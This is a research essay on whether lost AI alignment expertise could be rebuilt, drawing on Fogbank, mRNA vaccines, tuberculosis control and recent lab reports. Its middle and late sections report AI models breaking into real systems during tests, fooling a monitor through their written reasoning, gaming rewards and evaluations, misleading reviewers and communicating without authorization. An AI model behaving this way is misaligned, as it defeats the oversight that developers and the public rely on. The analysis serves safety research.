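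*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes what followed. Few records of the process survived, and almost everyone who knew how to do it had retired or left. The production plant had closed in the 1990s, and only a pilot plant for making small test quantities remained. The NNSA knew in 2000 that this was one of the largest risks in the program. It planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, and to practice in the pilot plant in the meantime.

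The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. Money for the pilot plant ran out in 2003 because other weapons had priority, and practice resumed a year later. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late.

The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix Fogbank, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep an idle assembly plant ready. The total was about 2% of the $3.1 billion the NNSA then estimated for the whole refurbishment.

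Later in 2009, Los Alamos's own journal published an account titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained." In the 1980s, one of the raw materials contained an impurity that Fogbank needed to form properly, but modern processing removed it. The original makers did not know the impurity mattered, so even a complete record of what they thought they were doing would have left it out. The new makers add it deliberately and control the amount. *Curating the Stockpile*, a note from the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, cites the account as proof that the weapons complex only had to give the task some emphasis.

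People disagree about whether Fogbank is a case of lost knowledge. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the NNSA denied having lost the knowledge but admitted that retirements had made the work harder. It said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The Center read the audit as showing bad management. GAO's findings give this reading some support. The delay in opening the plant almost exactly matches the program's delay, and the manager in charge of the warhead had no authority over the plant's construction.

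But the management mattered so much because the NNSA had to relearn how to make Fogbank. If it had still been making Fogbank every year, it would not have needed two years of practice or a new plant. The plant was the first new manufacturing building at its site in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train the staff and calibrate the instruments. The contractor's dispute with the NNSA over safety rules is the sort of trouble we would expect if coordination is a skill that fades, as Sims thought.

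Fogbank also shows that a specialty can disappear in much less than two generations. The attempt to restart production came little more than a decade after it ended, and the weapons laboratories had stayed open throughout. The laboratories also made the recovery affordable, because they had chemists, samples, test equipment and better simulations than in 2000, when Los Alamos's models were too crude to show that a substitute would work. A country that had also closed its laboratories would have had to rebuild far more than one material.

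### Which alignment skills are written down

Sorting alignment skills this way takes more guesswork, because the field has nothing like half a century of history and fifty interviews to draw on. Much of the knowledge is explicit. If somebody had kept the files, a team starting in 2036 could download the code for an automated audit, the benchmarks that companies used to compare models, and papers on how to build model organisms.

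Stored AI models are better in one respect than anything the weapons laboratories could store, because they can be copied exactly. Two warheads with the same design differ slightly, and somebody has to judge whether the difference matters. A new team could rerun the 2026 experiments on the 2026 models and compare its results with the published ones, much as a trainee weapons designer once compared predictions with tests.

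The skill of judging a transcript is harder to record. Anthropic's staff first leaned toward an innocent explanation of the Mythos 5 break-in and changed their minds after replaying it. Their method is now written down for anyone to follow, but the suspicion that made someone think the replay was worth running is not. Researchers probably acquire that suspicion by reading many transcripts beside a colleague who disagrees with them.

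Spotting a flawed evaluation takes similar experience. A test's documentation describes what the test measures, but nobody can list everything it leaves out. Anthropic's auditors built an impossible and ambiguous exercise only after the break-ins, although it was easy to write once someone had thought of it. Experienced evaluators are useful for guessing where the next gap will be.

Knowledge of which approaches failed, and why, differs from tacit knowledge because people could write most of it down, though they usually don't. Researchers publish methods that work but may only message colleagues about an idea that wasted three months. Anthropic dropped its restraint exercises for Mythos 5 after finding little evidence that they helped, and outsiders know this only because the company disclosed it when explaining an accident. If the team had dispersed in the meantime, its successors could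 have copied the released model's training, found that it passed the audits, and repeated the mistake. A field that expected to shrink could save much of this knowledge by paying people to record their failures before they left.

People sometimes draw the wrong lesson from a failure, as the makers of Fogbank misunderstood why their process worked. A training method might work because of a feature of the data that nobody has noticed. As long as the same people keep using similar data, they have no reason to find out.

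Research taste, which MATS Research's interviewees found so hard to teach, is also a tacit skill, and so is knowing whose judgment to trust. Working across specialties may be another. Explaining the Mythos 5 incidents required people who knew how the company had trained the model and people who could interpret what it had done, and the two groups had to get along well enough to share what they knew.

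### Audits in the hands of people who did not build them

Tacit knowledge can become explicit, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, when people turn some of their skills into procedures or machines. Alignment researchers are doing this quickly. An automated audit, for example, puts part of a transcript reader's judgment into an AI model that anyone with the file can run. If this continued, most of a retired researcher's skill might be stored in files, and the dispersal of researchers would matter much less than it did for nuclear weapons.

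The history of weapons simulation suggests a limit to how much expertise software can preserve. Simulation codes captured much of what designers knew, but not their sense of when to distrust the codes. An AI auditor has the same problem. Anthropic's monitoring system passed nearly everything in the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's written reasoning as accurate. A researcher who saw that happen will check a clean report more carefully. Someone who inherits the monitor ten years later, without that experience, may take a clean report as good news. They could read about the old failure, but by then both the models and the ways of fooling a monitor would have changed.

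Over-trust in audits would be worst if alignment looked easy, which is the situation the argument for a standing core addresses. Companies would keep running audits because they are cheap, and the scores would stay good. Few people would be left who had seen an audit fail, so companies would have little reason to ask whether the scores still meant anything. Weapons designers had nuclear tests to correct them when the moratorium ended, but when an audit misses a well-hidden fault, nothing corrects the error until the fault does some damage.

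### Can a field this young be uninvented?

Uninvention in the strict sense seems unlikely. MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined a gap so long that nobody who had done the work was still alive. A lull in alignment research might last five or ten years, and most of the people who left would still be working, many of them in jobs that involve AI models.

Researchers who returned would be out of practice. On the earlier guesses, with half of those who left willing to return, after ten years 100 departures would leave fifty people who each remembered a little, together equivalent to about five researchers. Unlike an archive, these people could remind one another of what they had forgotten and teach beginners.

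Alignment research is also a young field, which limits how much there is to lose. Much of what researchers do with reasoning models dates from after late 2024. If recreating a skill is about as hard as creating it was, a skill that took three years to develop should take about three years to recover, given as many able people and as much money. Recovery could take longer, though, since all the nuclear programs in the table took longer than the American original, for several reasons besides lost skill.

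The outlook for alignment is worse than it was for the bomb, because everyone who built a nuclear weapon after 1945 knew that it could be done. A team that returned to alignment after it proved hard would know that the methods of the 2020s had worked for a while and then stopped, but would have no proof that any other method would work.

The systems being studied would also have changed. A warhead from 1980 ages, but its design stays the same, so a veteran designer's judgment still applies to it. An alignment researcher returning in 2036 would face systems that nobody had studied while the field was dispersed. Some of the work would be new research, which even a perfect archive could not shorten. This weakens the case for preserving old skills and strengthens the case for keeping some people working on each new generation of models, since they would at least have followed the changes.

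Individual specialties are more easily lost than the field as a whole. If the two organizations that specialize in AI control closed and left few notes, their expertise could be lost within a few years, as happened with Fogbank, even while "AI safety" as a whole kept growing. If the rest of the field were intact, people with related skills would probably rebuild the specialty in a year or two.

Just as later bomb programs drew on nuclear power and conventional explosives, a dispersed alignment field could draw on the many thousands of people who train and test AI models for a living. How much they could help depends on how similar alignment work is to their current work.

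## Whether alignment skill is separable from general machine-learning skill

Separability is the degree to which alignment skill differs from general machine-learning skill. It can be measured by how many months a strong machine-learning researcher who has never worked on alignment, given computing power and access to a model, needs to produce something an experienced alignment researcher would use. If that takes one month, a company that finds alignment harder than it expected could reassign its own staff and have a working alignment team by the next quarter. If it takes three years, the company could not quickly replace the alignment researchers who had left.

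Nobody seems to have run this test. The closest thing to it is the record of the fellowships that train newcomers.

Whether alignment skill is separable from general machine-learning skill probably depends on the type of work. Some researchers develop training fixes, which change a model's behavior through new data or rewards. Others design evaluations, such as audits, or do interpretability. A smaller number work on theory, studying what could make a system trustworthy even if people could no longer check its work.

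### What the fellowships show

The MATS fellowship lasts 12 weeks, and about three-quarters of fellows continue for another six to 12 months. MATS reports that its first 446 fellows co-authored more than 150 papers and that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Anthropic's four-month program requires strong Python skills but no PhD, published papers or previous machine-learning experience, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* reports that more than 80% of fellows in one earlier cohort produced papers. More than 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic.

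On these figures, an able beginner can produce publishable alignment research within months, though the publication records in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* suggest that it usually takes longer. For each of cohorts 6 to 8, the table combines two groups that MATS lists separately.

| MATS cohort | Fellows tracked | With at least one publication | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
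| 6 | 75 | 57 | 76% |
| 7 | 73 | 56 | 77% |
| 8 | 96 | 57 | 59% |
| 9 | 87 | 12 | 14% |

Cohort 9 had about six months to publish, and cohort 6 had about two years. If the cohorts are evenly spaced, a typical fellow's first paper appears after roughly a year. Fellows spend part of that year writing up their work and waiting for reviewers, so they probably get useful results earlier.

About 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in the summer 2026 MATS program, so fellows are not typical beginners. But a company rebuilding an alignment team would also pick its best people, so this selection may not distort the answer much. The amount of mentoring is a bigger problem. MATS has about 100 mentors for those 120 fellows, so its records measure how quickly a talented newcomer becomes useful with an experienced researcher close at hand, which most newcomers would not have after a dispersal.

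General skill is also a poor predictor of who does well. MATS (2026) found that applicants' scores on a standard coding test predicted admission fairly well in three cohorts but had about zero correlation with mentors' later ratings. All the fellows had already met a high standard, so the test might still distinguish good engineers from poor ones in a wider group. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that everything on the application together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. The rest could reflect a distinct research skill that applications don't measure, or equally the luck of getting a good project or a compatible mentor.

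Being able to publish is also different from being ready for a job. MATS reports that mentors in its winter 2023–24 program judged that 77% of the scholars they evaluated could publish a top conference paper within a year, but that only 41% could get an offer from an AI safety team. Job offers depend on vacancies as well as skill, so the gap between these figures overstates the difference.

Fellowships provide credentials and connections as well as training. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the program had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The survey was opt-in, so it favors satisfied alumni, but it suggests that some fellows could already do much of the work and mainly needed someone to vouch for them.

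### The same tools for different questions

The methods of alignment research overlap heavily with those of ordinary machine learning. Anthropic's alignment science team says it does "machine learning research", and many of the papers on its blog involve fine-tuning, classifiers, benchmarks or reinforcement learning.

How far general skills carry over to alignment research depends on the subfield. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimated how strongly each of an applicant's scores affected whether mentors in each subfield chose them.

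| Score | Interpretability | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.16 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| Relevant research skill | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Software engineering | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Soft skills | 0.21 | −0.43 | 0.46 |

Interpretability mentors mostly wanted mathematics and research experience, which many physicists and machine-learning researchers have. The five scores were worst at predicting whom evaluation mentors chose. Perhaps those mentors wanted something the scores didn't measure, such as a talent for imagining how a model might misbehave. But mentors in each subfield chose only 41 to 60 people. The figures also leave out theory, and they measure what mentors wanted rather than who did good work.

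The argument for a distinct skill is that alignment researchers use these tools for a different purpose. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, contrasts alignment with research on making models more capable. A capabilities researcher trains a model, checks its score on a benchmark, adjusts the training and tries again. The score usually measures something close to what the researcher wants. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a deployed model will do something harmful, and can't safely find out by deploying it and waiting. They have to use substitutes, such as audits or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about how the deployed model will behave.

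So a good machine-learning researcher may come to alignment with the wrong habit. Improving the score is right when the score is reliable, but in alignment a sudden improvement is sometimes a reason to check the test for faults.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview in February 2026. Staff had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, so it would have seemed to be getting more honest to someone watching only the reward.

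An alignment researcher also needs threat models, which are specific accounts of how a system could cause harm. Without Hubinger's account of an agent that behaves well in training to protect its goals, a newcomer would have little reason to suspect a model that behaved perfectly. Newcomers also lack experienced researchers' knowledge of failed methods, much of which is never published.

None of these skills is unique to alignment. Computer security researchers also think about attackers, and medical statisticians routinely distrust good results. A researcher new to alignment can read the threat models in an afternoon. Learning when to act on a suspicion probably takes longest, since investigating every odd result would leave no time for other work.

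### Anthropic's 150 engineers

In April 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work within weeks, so the move isn't the test described above. The company also rotated researchers out of model training into safeguards and security, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the engineers' new work only as "security work".

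The episode shows that a determined company can reassign people quickly when the tasks are clear. Anthropic gave each team strict criteria to meet before it could return to its old job, and most teams had met them by early summer. An engineer can verify that a computing cluster blocks outbound traffic, but it would be much harder to write a criterion for establishing that a model no longer has bad intentions.

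Work closer to alignment went less smoothly at the same company that spring. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice tasks, called environments, and a model that can cheat in them may learn to cheat elsewhere. The company was producing environments faster than it could check them, so it froze changes for about a month and flagged possible problems in more than 10% of those in use. Some flawed environments stayed in training longer because human reviewers had dismissed automated monitors' warnings as false alarms.

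Those reviewers may have lacked the suspicion that experienced alignment researchers have, or they may have had it but been in a hurry. Either way, they had good tools and a clear warning and still made the wrong decision, so moving more staff to the problem might not have fixed it.

### Coronavirus vaccines

Vaccine developers faced a similar question in January 2020, when a new coronavirus appeared and only a small group of specialists had been working on vaccines against related viruses.

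The general skill was making messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, which instruct the body's cells to build a harmless piece of a virus. Companies such as Moderna and BioNTech had spent years on the technology and could adapt it to almost any virus by changing the mRNA sequence. But they needed to know which piece the cells should build. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein that changes shape in the process, and the immune system makes its most useful antibodies against the protein's original shape.

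A small collaboration that included the US National Institutes of Health had worked out how to hold the spike in that shape. In MERS, a coronavirus identified in 2012, they found that changing two of the protein's building blocks was enough (Pallesen and colleagues, 2017). In January 2020 the specialists applied the same two changes to the new virus. Moderna's vaccine entered its first human trial 66 days after scientists released the viral genome (Corbett and colleagues, 2020). BioNTech and Pfizer used the same changes. Both vaccines prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases in their main trials.

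In *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, Lalani and colleagues (2023) traced $337 million in American public funding for the research behind the vaccines before the pandemic. They found that the total had reached at least $31.9 billion by March 2022, most of it for buying doses.

The specialists' MERS work took about five years from the discovery of the virus to publication, but a company with general skills could use the result within days because it amounted to a one-line instruction. Dispersing the specialists in 2013 might have meant that nobody had this result, whereas dispersing them in 2018 would have done it little harm.

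The specialists' contribution was useful but perhaps not essential. AstraZeneca's vaccine used an unmodified spike and still prevented about 70% of cases in its first combined analysis. CureVac's vaccine used both mRNA and the two changes but was only about 48% effective. It lacked a chemical modification to the RNA that the successful mRNA vaccines used, and it was tested against newer variants of the virus.

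Outsiders are less useful in alignment than in vaccine development because they have no equivalent trial to show whether a method they borrow works. A trial with tens of thousands of volunteers showed within months whether a coronavirus vaccine worked, so even a company with no coronavirus experience could trust the result.

### How long a newcomer might need

This evidence supports only rough guesses about how long a strong machine-learning researcher would need to learn alignment research. The figures below are for a researcher who can get help from experienced alignment researchers.

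| Subfield | What carries over | What is new | Time to useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training fixes | Nearly all the methods | Knowing whether a fix is real | One to three months |
| Evaluation | Engineering, statistics | Imagining failures nobody has tested for | A few months to run tests, a year or more to design good ones |
| Interpretability | Mathematics, experimental skill | Specialized methods | Three to 12 months |
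| Theory | Some mathematics | Most of the subject | Unknown, possibly years |

Without mentors, newcomers might still learn to do training fixes about as quickly, because they can copy published methods and check the results on existing benchmarks. Evaluation would suffer more, because it depends most on judgment and a bad evaluation can look just like a good one. So the third premise, that lost capacity is slow to rebuild, holds for part of the field but looks weak for training fixes. AI systems are also taking over that kind of work fastest.

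### How much research AI already does

By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all the research code on Anthropic's alignment team, according to Leike's *Alignment is not solved*. A year earlier, people had written most of it by hand. Claude could also run standard experiments mostly on its own and did most of the transcript reading. Since early 2025, Claude models had been able to pass the team's interview on brainstorming research ideas.

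In an informal poll around November 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. That is a large effect for software, but it also means the managers valued the remaining people far more than the tools.

Leike thinks research taste could remain a bottleneck, since nobody knows how to score it. But he estimates that decisions requiring taste take up very little of his team's time. A model without taste could try many ideas, discard the dull ones and repeat the interesting results until people trusted them. He thinks researchers only need to build an automated alignment researcher that is as good as they are and that they trust more than themselves, which can then align a superintelligence.

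An early experiment gave some support to this plan. Anthropic announced the experiment in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the details. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's often mistaken answers. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days at a cost of about $18,000, reached 0.97.

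The gains did not carry over well. When the team tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems, it improved the result by half a point, within the noise. The agents also looked for shortcuts, such as noticing that the most common answer to a math problem was often the right one. Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents could not game.

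### The August 2026 study

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried the approach on ten known problems, including deception, flattery of users, leaking private information and gaming rewards. For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours and shared their results so they could build on each other's work. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, saw the model's score and tried again.

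The score measured how much of the distance to perfection a method covered. For each benchmark,

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that improved from 0.5 to 0.8 closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. An agent's total was the geometric mean of these percentages across three to five benchmarks, so it was zero if the model failed to improve on any one of them. An agent that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, where an ordinary average would give 40%. This scoring rewarded broad changes in behavior over tricks that worked on one test.

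The rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's answers or using test data, and disqualified any fix that made the model measurably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the ten failures. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

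For comparison, 28 people each had up to eight hours to propose a method. All had spent at least a year in technical AI safety, and the average was 2.5 years. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

This comparison favored the agents. The people never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero after the study excluded ideas that damaged the model's other abilities. Anthropic's chart for deception shows 85% for the agents and 20% for the humans, but the 20% is the average of six people's ideas. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one, which would mean that person closed roughly two-thirds of the gap in a single try. Chen and colleagues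 do not treat the result as a direct contest. They suggest that people should choose the benchmarks, agents should search for methods, and people should then refine those methods.

More direct evidence on separability comes from comparing two sets of 30 runs. In one set the agents started from a human researcher's idea, and in the other they chose their own direction. Both sets did about equally well, so the researchers' experience, which averaged 2.5 years, added nothing measurable to the search for training fixes.

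The agents did, however, read a survey of existing research before each search. On flattery, 98% of their methods followed one published technique. In a single trial run without the survey, they closed 20.7% of the gap, compared with 29.4% with it. People had also built the benchmarks and defined each failure. A team facing a new kind of failure after the field had dispersed would have no research on it to read and no benchmark for measuring progress.

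Chen and colleagues describe much the same limits in their own study. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Others may appear only when a model works independently for days, which a half-hour experiment can't reproduce. They did not test whether the fixes would survive later reinforcement learning, which caused some of the worst model behavior of 2025. The blog version's title includes the claim that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures, but the paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" ones.

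In another experiment, closer to what a company would need, Claude Sonnet 5, the weaker model, wrote training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score came from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 had been optimizing against. The result is promising for the ten measured behaviors but is little evidence about any others.

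### If the replacements are in doubt too

Suppose companies let their alignment researchers go because AI systems can do the work, and alignment then proves hard. This would mean that the training people trusted had produced models worse than they looked, and that the audits had missed it. The automated researchers would have come from the same training and passed the same audits, so people would have most reason to doubt them when they needed their work.

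Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research involves tasks where human judgment is unreliable, such as deciding what a clean audit implies about a more capable model. An AI trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that humans approve of, and may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Their example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

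Checking is less useful when reviewers share errors. Suppose three reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in 1,000. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three miss it one time in ten, and a thousand copies would do no better. Human researchers also share errors, sometimes across a whole field for decades, but they differ more from one another than copies of a model do.

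The August study has a small version of this problem. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so the 2.4% would leave out any kind of cheating that Opus 4.8 does not recognize. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning. But written reasoning of this kind fooled the monitor in the Mythos 5 incident.

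Checking only the important decisions may not be enough either, and nobody could double-check every decision an agent makes. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* points out that an agent exercises judgment throughout an experiment, from how it structures the code to which patterns it reports.

This objection has several partial answers. People don't need to trust an automated researcher when a benchmark can measure its results, so automated work on known failures would hold up fairly well if alignment proved hard. A company could also use models from different developers, which should share fewer errors, though they learn from much of the same text. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests having automated researchers improve the methods used to check them, including ways to detect scheming.

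A company could also go back to an older model. If the failure appeared only in systems from 2030, a stored copy of a 2026 model might still be trusted to do research, much as Sonnet 5 worked on a model stronger than itself. Its only information about the newer systems would be what people gave it to read. If the reversal showed that the 2026 audits had missed something, people would have reason to doubt the older model too. Somebody would have to decide which of its results to believe, and experienced evaluators would be hardest to replace in that work.

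## Warning time and rebuild time

The fourth premise in the argument for keeping research capacity is that warning time would be shorter than rebuild time. Warning time is the time between noticing a reversal and the date by which people need solutions. Rebuild time is the time a dispersed field needs to return to a given level of useful output. If a reversal came with six years' warning and the field could recover in four, funders could let the researchers go and hire again when the evidence changed.

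Nobody can measure warning time or rebuild time in advance. The date by which people need solutions is especially vague. It might be when a company releases a model too capable for people to check, or when a company gives such a model control that the company can't take back. People who agree about everything else could still disagree about that date by years.

### The stages of rebuilding

Rebuilding begins when funders and managers accept the evidence that alignment is hard. That may take days after a public disaster, or years if the evidence is a series of odd results that each have an innocent explanation. Then somebody has to raise money. A company can do that within weeks, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, but a foundation that had closed its AI program would have to hire someone to run it before making any grants.

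Hiring takes months, and training takes longer. In the MATS records, it takes about a year to reach a first paper. New colleagues also have to learn to work as a team before they can produce useful results.

Most of these stages can overlap. An organization can advertise jobs while it is still raising money, and beginners can do useful experiments during their training. But acceptance has to come first, because organizations won't hire people to solve a problem they don't believe in.

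### How fast a small field can grow

A simple formula gives a rough length for hiring and training together. If a field grows at a steady rate,

years needed = doubling time × log₂(target size / starting size).

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 600 technical researchers in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. At that pace of one doubling every three years, a field that had shrunk to 60 researchers would take about ten years to grow back to 600, and one that had shrunk to 200 would take nearly five. If money and urgency made the field double every year, it would take 3.3 years to grow back from 60 and 1.6 years from 200.

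| Growth of the field | Years from 60 to 600 | Years from 200 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 21% a year | 12.1 | 5.8 |
| 26% a year (doubling in three years) | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| 35% a year | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 100% a year (doubling every year) | 3.3 | 1.6 |

The 21% comes from a curve the author fitted to data from 2010 to 2025. It is probably too low because the author assumed every organization had always been its present size, which makes the early field look too big. The three-year doubling is probably too fast because the 2022 count missed some organizations. The 35% is the midpoint of one reader's guess at how fast the number of people working on AI capabilities is growing.

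Doubling every year would require many mentors. A field that doubles in three years adds about one newcomer a year for every four researchers, while one that doubles every year adds one for every researcher, including the previous year's newcomers. Half its members would have less than a year's experience, so a field of 600 rebuilt this quickly would be much weaker than the field of 600 that existed in 2025.

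Returning researchers would help if the reversal came soon. Under the earlier guesses about how many would return and how quickly their skills become outdated, the 540 who left would add the equivalent of about 135 current researchers after three years, raising a core of 60 to nearly 200. After 12 years they would add the equivalent of about 17.

Having to found new organizations is unlikely to slow a rebuild much. On the 2025 list, about 240 of the 600 researchers worked at organizations founded in 2023 or later. But these organizations could recruit from a field that already existed.

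### How far AI would advance in the meantime

METR tracks AI progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months.

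The quickest rebuild in the table takes 19 months. In that time, task length would grow about eightfold at the slowest of these rates, 23-fold at the AI Security Institute's rate and 90-fold at the fastest. The rebuilt field would be studying much more capable systems than the ones that caused the alarm.

These trends are of little use for predicting longer periods. Ten years of doubling every four months would multiply task length by a billion, so models would go from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about two million years. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and at least one model had reached that limit by spring 2026. In March METR also corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

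Task length also doesn't measure how hard alignment is. A model that can work for a month may be no harder to align than one that can work for a day, and may be able to do more of the alignment research itself. The comparison matters most to someone who expects alignment to become hard at a particular level of capability, such as when people can no longer check a model's work. If, when the alarm comes, task length still has to grow 23-fold to reach that level, a core of 200 that doubles every year would be back to 600 just in time, and a core of 60 would get there about two years late.

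### The people who would notice

Warning time starts when somebody notices the reversal, so a month's delay in noticing shortens it by a month. Noticing took a long time in 2026, even at companies with many safety researchers.

Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during tests in April, but the company did not find out for about three months. It began reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress who had asked for the company's records, told Anthropic that nothing in its reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

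An earlier break-in, from January, wasn't found until August. In July, Anthropic had used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of them. Staff found the missing set while gathering transcripts for METR's investigation. The company then ran an automated filter over 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million the filter flagged. This found no other case as serious.

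OpenAI had some of the evidence earlier but did not act on it. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI's own report acknowledged that in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team saw the company's models communicating without authorization, but nobody escalated the finding.

All these failures left written records, and the people who found them were looking for similar failures. Anthropic might never have found the January incident if METR had not needed the transcripts. Anthropic has said it generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the tests. If alignment had looked easy for several years, companies might have stopped keeping the transcripts, and METR might no longer exist to ask for them.

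Warning time and rebuild time are linked because the researchers who leave are the people most likely to notice that they are needed again. Suppose the first evidence of a reversal appears three years before people need solutions, and the field can double in size every year. A field that keeps 200 people notices after seven months, as Anthropic did with the January incident. It then has 29 months left and needs 19 to grow back to 600 people. A field that keeps 60 people takes two years to notice, so it has only 12 months left and needs 40 to grow back to 600.

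The two-year figure is a guess, and automated monitoring could shorten it. Claude read millions of transcripts in 2026, far more than people could have read, and a small team could run the same search. But somebody has to decide what to search for, and monitors can miss the worst cases, as one did with Mythos 5.

### Tuberculosis in New York City

New York lost track of tuberculosis in this way. The disease is a bacterial infection that spreads through the air, and patients have to take several drugs for months to cure it. If they stop early, the surviving bacteria may become resistant to the drugs. At the start of the 20th century, New York's program for controlling tuberculosis was a model for other countries.

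Tuberculosis funding fell as cases fell. *Treatment of Active Tuberculosis in Chicago, 2008-2011* dates the end of federal funding to 1972. New York City then nearly went bankrupt in 1975, and *The Impact of New York City's 1975 Fiscal Crisis* (Freudenberg, Fahs and colleagues, 2006) argues that budget decisions during the crisis contributed to the epidemics that followed. In 1979 the state ended a contract that had paid for half of the city's tuberculosis program. By 1988 the program had about 140 staff, and its clinics had fallen from 24 to eight.

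Reported tuberculosis cases in New York City reached their lowest point in 1978 and had nearly tripled by 1992. In *TB Notes* (2000), a newsletter from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Paula Fujiwara and Thomas Frieden, two directors of the city's tuberculosis program, write that staff were too busy with new infectious patients to search for the ones who had disappeared during treatment. Fewer than half of patients citywide completed it. Asked how it felt to watch cases rise every year, one longtime employee said, "We thought that's just the way it was." Experts warned repeatedly that the program was failing, but their warnings brought no new money.

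Hayward and Coker (2000), in *Could a tuberculosis epidemic occur in London as it did in New York?*, report that early in the epidemic New York also did not routinely record drug resistance or whether patients finished treatment. They write that the missing data delayed recognition of the problem, and that officials wrongly assumed tuberculosis was mainly a disease of immigrants.

One of the alarms came from Karen Brudney, a doctor who had worked on tuberculosis control in Nicaragua. She told the health department she suspected drug resistance was rising. Frieden, then a junior federal officer in the department, surveyed the whole city for a month in 1991. He found that 19% of the bacterial samples resisted both of the main drugs, compared with about 3% seven years earlier. Brudney had kept her skill by working in a country that still had an active tuberculosis program. If every country and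 company relied on the same encouraging audits, alignment researchers might have nowhere to keep theirs.

The rebuilding was quick once it began. Frieden took over the program, and its own doctors gave new employees their medical exams so that hiring would not take the usual months. The staff grew to more than 600, according to TB Online's *New York City struggling to contain rising TB cases*. Outreach workers watched patients take their pills, and *Drug resistance reversal* reports that the number of patients treated this way grew from fewer than 50 in 1983 to more than 1,200 in 1994. Cases fell 21% between 1992 and 1994, according to *Tuberculosis in New York City* (1995). Cases resistant to both main drugs fell from 441 in 1992 to 38 in 1998.

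According to Hayward and Coker, New York recognized in 1987 that it needed to act on tuberculosis but took five years, until 1992, to start a clear plan. The city then turned the epidemic around in about a year. Hayward and Coker put the cost of the epidemic at more than $1 billion by 1995. TB Online describes $1 billion as what the city spent on expanding its program, so it is unclear how much went to treating patients and how much to rebuilding.

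New York could recover so fast because doctors already had drugs that cured tuberculosis, and Baltimore had been supervising patients' treatment since 1978. Alignment researchers returning after a reversal would have to develop solutions as well as apply them, so they probably could not recover much faster than New York did.

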